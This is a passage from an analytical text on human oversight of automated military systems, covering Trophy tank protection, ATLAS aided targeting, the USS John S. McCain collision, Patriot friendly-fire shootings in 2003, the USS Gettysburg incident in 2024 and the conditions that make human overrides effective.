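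In its simplest form, that calculation needs the object's distance R and the angle θ between its course and a straight line to the vehicle's centre. If the object keeps flying straight, it will pass the centre at a distance of

d = R sin θ

A rocket 60 m away and 2 degrees off line will pass 2.1 m from the centre of its target. If the target is a tank 8 m long and 3.7 m wide, the rocket would hit it from the side but narrowly miss it from the front. An error of 1 degree in the measured course moves the predicted point by about a metre, enough to turn a hit into a miss. When the rocket is 30 m away, the same error moves the point only half as far, but at 300 m/s, waiting until then leaves a tenth of a second less to respond.

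If a rocket is going to hit the tank, Trophy fires projectiles that destroy the warhead or set it off early, and the tank's armour has to absorb what is left.

A rocket flying at 300 m/s reaches a tank 100 m away in 0.33 seconds. People take roughly a quarter of a second to press a button even when they are waiting for a simple signal, and by then the rocket would be 25 m from the tank. The crew therefore has to decide earlier, by switching the system on. They can then consider whether an attack is likely and who is nearby, but both may change many times before a rocket arrives.

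Israel Hayom's *Israeli tank protection system has transformed land warfare* (2021) describes a 2011 interception on the Gaza border. The crew were reporting a figure near a building when an alert sounded and a missile appeared. They did not understand what had happened and told one another they ought to be dead. This was an automation surprise, although the system had done what its designers intended.

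### Soldiers and bystanders near the vehicle

An interception throws out fragments that can hit soldiers walking beside the tank, whom its armour doesn't protect. Rafael told Breaking Defense that the risk of harming nearby troops or civilians was below 1 per cent. It also said that Israeli infantry still take cover behind tanks in combat, and that Trophy had intercepted missiles without injuring commanders who were looking out of their hatches. If the 1 per cent figure applies to each interception, the chance of hurting someone at least once in 50 interceptions could be nearly 40 per cent. But a warhead that reaches the tank also endangers the people around it, so intercepting a real threat may still leave them safer.

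A false activation has no such benefit. By early 2021 Trophy had run for more than a million hours, according to ASDNews' *Final Trophy Active Protection Systems Delivered to US Army* (2021). Even one false firing per 100,000 hours would have meant about ten false firings in that time. The public reports of DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, don't give a false-firing rate. They mention seven test firings in 2017 that measured the danger from fragments to soldiers on foot, but they don't give the results.

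A crew could switch the system off whenever infantry come close. In a town, however, infantry often walk beside tanks in streets where an attacker can fire from 100 m. The crew would also have to remember to switch the system back on.

### Test results and combat experience

In 2017 the US Army ran 46 live-fire tests of Trophy, which intercepted two of the three classes of threat it faced. The programme manager changed or dropped tests in which Rafael did not expect an interception to succeed. Most of the tests used the shell of a tank, which could not power the system. DOT&E considered it reasonable to assume that the reported performance was optimistic.

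The tests also showed that Trophy's weight unbalanced the turret. In June 2017 crews could not turn the turret by hand on slopes steeper than 5 degrees, so installing the automated system had weakened a manual fallback. By September the Army had reduced the problem enough for crews to fight with the extra weight.

The next phase was harder, with 62 live-fire tests, some in rain or near concrete walls. A tank platoon also exercised with Trophy in late 2018, but DOT&E (2019) noted that the platoon had no simulator for the system and no way to score casualties during the exercise. This made it harder for the soldiers to work out tactics, which is a serious gap because the crew's main decision is when to have the system on, and with whom nearby.

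DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)* (2023) judged Trophy effective, "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles". The details are classified.

Other systems performed worse. The Army tried Iron Curtain on its Stryker vehicles, but the armour was regularly damaged even when the interception succeeded, and the Army did not adopt the system. Iron Fist, on the Bradley, intercepted threats inconsistently because countermeasures failed to go off and launchers lost power. The Army reported much better results from October 2022, according to *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems* (Dunn, 2023).

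Trophy's makers say it has intercepted many attacks in combat since 2011 without injury to crews or soldiers on foot. Like the list of jets that Auto GCAS saved, this record covers only successes and leaves out the attacks that got through.

Rafael said in January 2025 that Trophy had stopped drones in tests the year before, according to Calibre Defence's *IAV 2025* (2025). A drone approaching at 20 m/s takes 5 seconds to cover 100 m, so a person might have time to veto an interception. A veto also matters more with drones, because friendly ones may be flying over the same tanks.

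### ATLAS and the gunner's attention

For each target, an Abrams tank crew has to find it, choose the ammunition, measure the range with a laser and fire. The US Army's experimental Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, or ATLAS, automates most of this work but leaves the firing to a soldier. In the sequence that C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes, an infrared sensor scans the surroundings, and a machine-learning model picks out possible targets and lines up their pictures on a touchscreen. When the soldier taps one, the gun turns to aim at it and the software proposes ammunition. The soldier can then fire, change the settings or reject the target.

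An Army video claimed that a crew using ATLAS could engage three targets in the time it now takes to engage one, but officials declined to say how much faster the system was. By October 2020, 44 soldiers had tried it without firing live ammunition. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that ranking targets by threat was still a planned upgrade.

Ranking affects which targets a gunner sees in time. If each picture takes 3 seconds to check, the gunner reaches the tenth after 27 seconds. If the software misses an enemy vehicle, the list has no picture of it, and a gunner busy with the list may not be searching for it.

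Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that tested the effect of ranking options. On a simulated battlefield, participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. The software gave them either plain facts about the possible pairings, such as distances, or one of three kinds of advice: a ranked list of every pairing, the best three, or the single best.

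When the advice was right, it improved accuracy more than the plain facts did, and the single best option helped most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of advice, even when a ranking kept every option on the screen, but not with the plain facts. The drop was greater when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent.

False cues can also be worse than missing ones. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, had 140 students and online workers look for tanks in still pictures of grassland. Icons marked the tanks, but for one group the software left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it marked some houses as tanks. The false icons impaired the search more. The type of error had less effect on participants' reported trust in the system, so they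 may not have noticed how much the false icons were hindering them. A designer could respond by marking fewer doubtful targets, but missing one enemy may be worse for a tank crew than checking several false targets.

Marking a person on a screen is also different from identifying them. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers in a virtual-reality task used camouflage to decide whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. Some camouflage was an almost even mixture of the friendly and enemy patterns. The software marked the approaching soldier with a yellow box or a soft glow, or left him unmarked, and it also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians. Participants misjudged 31 per cent of the friendly soldiers and 15 per cent of the enemies, and the markings made no clear difference to these errors.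 With the boxes, participants let the soldier come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 m on average instead of 27.7 m.

In the Army's own trials, tapping a picture moved the soldier's view to the new target, and soldiers easily lost track of where they had been searching. Engineers added a function that returns the view to its earlier position, according to Snyder (2021) in *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities*.

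Soldiers tried ATLAS on an Abrams in mock battles in California in November 2022 (The War Zone, *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*). The work has since spread to other platforms. In August 2025 the Army described a project with DARPA to put aided target recognition on small drones so that soldiers no longer have to search the video themselves (U.S. Army).

The Army is also developing two vehicles that could use such software, the M1E3 tank and the XM30, which is to replace the Bradley. In April 2026 it awarded $150 million for parts of a new thermal sensor for both, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Commits $150M to 3GEN FLIR Thermal Imaging* (2026). The 1st Cavalry Division was due to receive the first prototypes in autumn 2026, and an official told Breaking Defense that the Army could choose a winner in late spring 2027. It is unclear whether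 either vehicle will carry ATLAS itself.

### Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

A soldier may have to supervise uncrewed vehicles on top of other duties. If each vehicle runs on its own for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, it takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so an operator with no other duties could handle five at most. If radio calls and watching for attackers fill 60 per cent of the operator's time, the limit falls to two. If an unreliable aid also raises the attention each vehicle needs from 15 seconds to 25, the limit falls to one.

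Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report a similar limit in early results from a US Army research programme, where soldiers' main tasks severely restricted their ability to monitor even one uncrewed vehicle. In their own simulation, participants looked after one drone and one ground robot. They identified targets in the drone's video, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes.

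Some participants did everything by hand. Others had software that identified the drone's targets, either all the time or only when they had been noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map. Both kinds of help reduced workload and the number of missed changes, and help that depended on performance worked best. That kind of help might be too slow in combat, however, because it can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to detect from someone's performance that they are overloaded.

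More recent experiments use eye tracking instead. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), visual cues controlled by an eye tracker guided participants' attention in a simulated drone command centre. Performance improved, although 88 per cent of participants did not notice the cues. A follow-up, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), found that cues to more than one sense worked better than visual cues alone. Its participants had military training but were not mission commanders. If an unnoticed cue points to the wrong place, the operator has no reason to distrust it.

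Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that close human control amounts to micromanagement once robots become more autonomous. They propose that commanders instead set the intent, limits and acceptable risk, as they do for human subordinates. The experiments support the premise that one person can't closely direct many machines, but don't show that a machine would carry out an order as the commander meant it.

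### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. One sailor was controlling both steering and speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next console, the lee helm.

While shifting throttle control to another console, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering as well. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that the system was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked throughout from the other console.

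According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the crew had also separated the two throttles, which normally moved together. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm at first slowed only the port propeller. The starboard one kept pushing and swung the ship left, towards the tanker. Sailors at the backup steering station in the stern then briefly turned the rudder left as well.

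The ships collided about three minutes after the report of lost steering, GlobalSpec notes. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The bridge team spent those three minutes trying to recover steering, which had not failed. Some did not realise a collision was coming until it happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*.

The Navy's 2017 report largely blamed confusion over who had the helm, as summarised in The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017). The NTSB traced the collision to poor training, inadequate procedures and weak oversight by the Navy. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely, Professional Mariner reports. These explanations are compatible, but retraining the crew would not have changed a screen that made it easy to transfer steering control by accident.

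In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the destroyers' touch-screen controls with mechanical ones from summer 2020. A sailor can see and feel that two levers are out of line, but levers alone don't show which console controls the steering. On the McCain, the mode that seemed to offer the most direct human control had made it easier to lose track of who was steering. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies.

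## Friendly fire by Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British jet. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot after an Army officer lost track of what it would do when its launchers came off standby, much as the sailors on USS John S. McCain lost track of which console was steering their ship. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two jets returning to the aircraft carrier it was protecting. Investigators examined all three events, but the full Patriot reports are classified and the Navy blacked out parts of the Gettysburg report.

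### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their software classified the jet as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, and the symbol on their screen was heading straight for them. They got no reply to an IFF query, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributing factors, including the software's classification criteria and the jet's route home.

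The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew may also have counted the missing IFF reply twice, once as evidence in itself and once through the missile symbol, which the software had produced partly because there was no reply.

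Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before the engines started. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet responded to any query during the mission, and considered a power failure the most likely explanation. Some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and found them correctly set. There were procedures for flying home with a broken transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken.

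Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. Loading the codes would have helped only if the jet's transponder could still reply in Mode 1, which would have been impossible if a power failure had shut down the whole transponder.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link of its own and reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Planners had also written the procedures for returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries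 were.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. He may have counted from a later moment, but neither source defines its interval. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. With a minute, they could have watched the track for 20 seconds and still had 40 left to decide. With less than 10 seconds, waiting would have been very risky, and most of the responsibility would shift to the people who had designed the criteria and sent the battery out without its equipment.

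US and British officials emphasised different causes. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", and officials blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the jet, and listed the transponder among the contributing factors. These accounts are compatible, since a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, and narrower criteria or a working data link might have too.

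### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units began putting their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that it could prepare an engagement but not fire.

Radar interference then produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. At the battalion command post, the *tactical director*, who oversaw the batteries' engagements, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to be prepared. He either did not know that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles or forgot what that meant. The sequence can be laid out like the autopilot incident in which a captain unknowingly cancelled his own level-off.

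| Event | Launchers | What the director apparently expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False missile track appears | Standby | No launch | No launch |
| Director orders launchers to ready | Ready | Launchers wait for an order to fire | First available launcher fires |

The interceptor was flying towards a missile that did not exist when its seeker found a Navy F/A-18. The shot killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

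An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight, because it believed that enough evidence was available after launch to stop the engagement. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. The public accounts omit how long the missile flew, so it is hard to judge whether the director could have understood the evidence in time.

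| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile, from a false track |
| Time to decide | About one minute, or under 10 seconds | Unclear |
| Firing mode | Unclear | Automatic, with launchers on standby until the order |
| IFF | Jet's transponder faulty, battery's Mode 1 codes missing | Unclear |
| Links | Radio relay through another battery | Battalion in contact with its batteries |
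| Crew | Fully trained, but mainly on generic threats | Experience of those involved unclear |

The firing mode in the Tornado shooting remains uncertain. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate act but doesn't rule out automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, reports that the shootings were believed to have happened in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, describes Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic" but doesn't say which mode each battery used.

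A reply from the F/A-18's transponder might not have helped, even if the transponder was working. The software was following a false track rather than the jet, so it might not have linked the jet's reply to that track. Ballistic missiles don't carry transponders, so the lack of a reply from the supposed missile would have looked normal.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval in time, and that the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested.

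Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe. It requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, but the launchers do not have to be on standby (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The setting separates preparing a launcher from permitting it to fire, which the tactical director had confused.

### Why 18 per cent misleads

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This 18 per cent rate of friendly fire led Major General Vane to ask for the study on which Hawley worked.

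The figure depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements, and if Iraq had fired none, 100 per cent. Friendly pilots would have faced the same danger in each case. The figure is also imprecise because 11 shots is a small sample. If the shots are treated as a random sample, two mistakes would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

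The Defense Science Board instead considered the number of coalition flights, about 41,000 sorties in 30 days among some 60 Patriot batteries. The same two shootings can look very common or extremely rare, depending on the total they are compared with.

| Friendly aircraft shot down as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot engagements | 2 / 11 | 18 per cent |
| Coalition sorties | 2 / 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
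| Possible pairings of a sortie with a battery | 2 / (41,000 × 60) | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The last figure makes the system look safer than it was, because no aircraft flew past all 60 batteries. A fair measure would count the times a friendly aircraft passed within range of a battery that was free to fire, but that number isn't public. The Board is still right that with millions of possible encounters, even a very rare failure will probably kill someone.

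US units fired at ten tracks the software had classified as ballistic missiles, and one of those tracks was false. They fired at only one track classified as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it fits the British finding that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

These counts exclude near misses. In late March a Patriot battery locked its radar on to a US F-16, SpaceNews reports. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Bertuccelli's presentation lists no injuries. The incident isn't among the 11 engagements because Patriot launched nothing, although it also began with a failure to tell friend from enemy. The software may also have misclassified other friendly aircraft that nobody fired at.

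The Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Commanders therefore could not respond to the shootings by withdrawing the system. They needed to keep its speed against ballistic missiles while making it less likely to fire at aircraft.

### Hawley's diagnosis

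In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the shootings to decisions made over 20 years. Designers had automated as many functions as they could and left operators to deal with whatever the software couldn't handle. Nobody had established what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

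Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem or make sure that crews learned about it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened trust in the system. The Army then cut crew training and the experience it expected of crews, and its usual postings put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

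Hawley concludes that inadequately trained operators and extensive automation can together produce "a de facto fully automated system". If the software mislabels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the battery fires at it unless the crew catches the error. If the crew never questions a label, the battery fires at every mislabelled aircraft, whether the system waits for the crew's approval or only allows the crew to veto.

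The F/A-18 shooting is a useful test of Hawley's diagnosis because commanders had just added a human check, with almost no time to retrain anyone. If Hawley is right, the check should have added little protection, and it did fail within two weeks. But the error was mode confusion, whereas Hawley's diagnosis of the crews centres on automation bias. Rather than simply approving a wrong recommendation, the tactical director gave an order that he thought would prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode it permitted them to fire.

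The shooting shows that a person can be part of the firing sequence without controlling it. The published accounts don't describe the director's experience, so we can't conclude from the shooting that he was poorly trained. Training could have helped if he did not know how the launchers would behave. If he knew but forgot under pressure, a design that required separate consent would have been more reliable than more training.

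The Tornado shooting fits the idea of unquestioning trust better, though more expertise might not have been enough there either. An expert might have wondered whether Iraq had such a missile or waited for the track to change. But the battery had no data link, no Mode 1 codes and only a relayed voice connection to its headquarters. In *Not by widgets alone*, Hawley says that for effective control, crews need both the technical means to understand the situation and the expertise to interpret what they see. These two requirements account for the Tornado shooting better than his remark about poorly trained crews alone.

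The claim would be impossible to disprove if every friendly-fire shooting counted as proof of poor training. Hawley himself has written that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people supervising such systems. A better test would give crews with known levels of experience the same misclassified tracks and compare how many they caught. Similar errors recurred in a later operational test of Patriot, where the crews' preparation had fallen short of its goals, but the test had no better-prepared crews for comparison.

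Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board's findings confirmed the system had performed as designed. But software can perform as designed even when its criteria are too broad. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, argued that operators could play a larger part without adding much time to the decision. His view is plausible if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, but much less so if it had under 10 seconds.

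### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 21 December 2024 the carrier Harry S. Truman launched strikes against the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating the group's air defence, but its crew had not taken part in planning the strikes. The change surprised the ship's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object. The plan for the jets' defensive role had not reached every unit involved, according to an Air Force Times report on the Navy's investigation.

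Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and identities, had failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but its performance had been poor for weeks. The cruiser's IFF also had intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old data, did not show Mode 5 replies, or failed to match them with tracks shared by other units. The War Zone reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF wasn't working. They also had fewer ways to check, because the ship's own radar coverage was reduced for a helicopter landing and the warning aircraft overhead had radar problems.

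As the jets came back, the watch believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two Super Hornets heading for the carrier appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and people on the cruiser took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the ship fired a Standard missile at a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's crew had been looking for a drone and at first thought the missile was meant for the drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, and it destroyed the aircraft.

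The crew of the jet behind saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the cruiser and turn towards them. They switched on the afterburners and held off ejecting for a moment. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The strike group's lawyer noticed the mistake almost immediately, at 11:25, on seeing friendly symbols where the staff had seen an enemy cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could not have saved either jet. An immediate order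 might have prevented the launch at the jet behind and would have protected the third jet sooner.

### What an unnoticed fault does to the evidence

The IFF fault was most dangerous because the watch crew did not know about it. In the earlier IFF example, 50 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft gave no correct reply, so a silent aircraft had a one in six chance of being hostile. If the battery's own equipment also fails half the time, it misses replies from 500 of the 1,000 friendly aircraft, and another 25 give no correct reply for the same reasons as before. With the 10 hostile aircraft, 535 appear silent, and each has only about a 2 per cent chance of being hostile.

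An operator who thinks the equipment is working would still estimate the chance at 17 per cent, about nine times too high. An operator who knows about the fault can give almost no weight to a missing reply and look for other evidence. A reliable warning that the IFF has failed would therefore be useful even before anyone can repair it.

The watch's belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse, because it implied that an unidentified object heading for the ships was unlikely to be friendly. The watch could have checked this belief against the carrier's list of aircraft still flying, without radar or IFF. However, the watch may not have had enough time, and the two ships were poorly coordinated, giving aircrews conflicting information that night.

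### Software, training and command

The Navy's findings divide roughly into three groups, although some items belong to more than one.

| Kind of cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equipment and software | Link 16 was unreliable, and the IFF dropped, delayed or misplaced replies |
| Training and teamwork | The cruiser had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and its watch skipped steps and did not correct the captain |
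| Command decisions | Leaders left the cruiser out of strike planning and did not deal with known faults, the captain fired, and nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes |

The software faults alone were not enough to cause the shooting. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting, and officers said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, yet most of those ships did not fire at friendly jets. The faults still mattered, because a working IFF system would have identified the Super Hornets correctly.

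U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes in its short summary: too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up firmly when they think a superior is wrong. The summary doesn't mention software, so the event looks more like a human failure there than in the full investigation.

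The investigation held Hodges responsible, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. It also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting, and that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. The Navy removed him from command about a month after the shooting. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to judge the combined risk from the group's equipment and level of skill.

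These findings are in slight tension. The captain depended on people and equipment to bring him "all the information available", and much of the information showing that the jets were friendly never reached his console. But he could have known that the data link and IFF had been failing for weeks, and could have demanded more evidence before firing. The investigation criticised him partly because he had been in a position to understand and reduce those weaknesses beforehand.

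The captain probably decided to fire, rather than Aegis firing automatically. The investigation repeatedly refers to his decision to shoot, though the public accounts do not specify the firing mode. Automation contributed mainly to the tactical picture on which he based that decision. If he did approve the shot, requiring human approval would not have changed much.

### Repairs

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to a senior officer quoted by The War Zone. The work included the IFF problem that had affected Gettysburg. Another officer said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems across the fleet, so some ships may still need fixes. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

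The same kind of problem had already come up after the Patriot shootings. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that exercises had revealed this before the war. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Mode 5 has since replaced Mode 4, but on Gettysburg the display sometimes failed to show Mode 5 replies.

The British response to the Tornado shooting dealt with unnoticed faults more directly. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. A ship could similarly test its own IFF by regularly querying a helicopter whose position it already knows, and warn the watch if no reply appeared on the screen. This would catch a lasting fault but could miss an intermittent one.

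The Board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over Patriot. Corridors alone might not be enough, since the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures and still met the software's criteria for a missile.

### A wrong label and a missing one

The crews of the Tornado and the Super Hornets were at risk because operators' screens did not identify their aircraft as friendly. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. On Gettysburg, the jets appeared as "unknown", and the watch team concluded that they were cruise missiles. Public accounts don't make clear how much the cruiser's software contributed to that conclusion.

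The two situations call for different information on the display. When the system gives a track a confident label, the crew needs to know how strongly the evidence supports it. The Patriot crew would have learned more from "Anti-radiation missile: descending, no IFF reply" than from a symbol, because many friendly jets descend and some don't reply. If a track is marked "unknown", the crew needs to know why. "No reply" and "IFF not working" should lead to very different judgments, but they can look the same on a screen.

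Extra information takes time to read, which limits its value in a short engagement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could probably have used one more line of text if they had a minute. The F/A-18 incident would have needed a different remedy, because the object on the screen did not exist. A warning that interference was affecting the radar might have helped, as might a message that the launcher would fire as soon as it became ready.

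The crew of USS Vincennes had a working civilian code and altitude data but misread them. On Gettysburg, some of the evidence never reached the watch. Better displays might help in both cases, but on Gettysburg they would first have needed reliable information.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters came down shortly after 7 a.m. Kuwait time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) reports that US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down during combat that included Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait accepted responsibility.

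Early reports suggested that ground-launched missiles had hit the three US F-15s. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each jet. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the initial incident reports. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the account. Central Command declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved, because an investigation was under way.

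Later reports confirmed that the three jets were lost to friendly fire, but not why it happened. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti friendly fire. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to the US Congress, also counted the jets as friendly-fire losses. As of early October 2026, neither government appears to have published findings on who fired, what the pilot could see or whether the jets' IFF was working.

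If the newspaper's account is right, a person chose the targets and fired, so removing automatic firing from air defence would not prevent this kind of accident. The reported circumstances resemble those on Gettysburg. An Iranian drone had just killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge when the jets appeared on their radar. The sources said those forces had declared the jets hostile. That declaration could have come from a person, software or both, so even if a pilot fired the shot, the error might have begun with a mislabelled track.

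The number of jets also suggests a single mistaken belief. If a pilot misidentified one friendly aircraft in a thousand, and each error were independent, three errors in a row would occur once in a billion times. But once a pilot or crew has decided that a group of aircraft is hostile, each new aircraft in the group seems hostile too. Gettysburg's crew likewise targeted three jets, and the radio call after the first missile was the best chance to correct them. Requiring human approval for every shot gives little protection if the same person holds the same mistaken belief about each target.

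## What makes a human override effective

An override works only if the person has time to use it, information that could reveal an error, a correct understanding of what the system will do, and the authority to act on doubts.

| Condition | What the person needs | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Longer than it takes to notice, judge and act | The Uber operator in Tempe, who had 0.2 seconds' warning |
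| Independent information | Evidence that could contradict the software | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado without a data link |
| Understanding | A correct idea of what will happen if they act and if they don't | The tactical director who ordered launchers to ready |
| Authority | Permission to stop the system, and people who will obey | The aircrews and sailors whose calls to stop went unheeded on Gettysburg |

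If each condition held in nine engagements out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two-thirds of engagements. Strengthening one condition can also weaken another. For example, an extra line of text on the screen gives the operator more information but takes time to read.

### The Navy's TADMUS display

After the Vincennes shooting, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. The Navy also had in mind USS Stark, whose captain had held fire against the Iraqi jet that attacked his ship. A better display therefore had to help crews both hold fire and fire in time.

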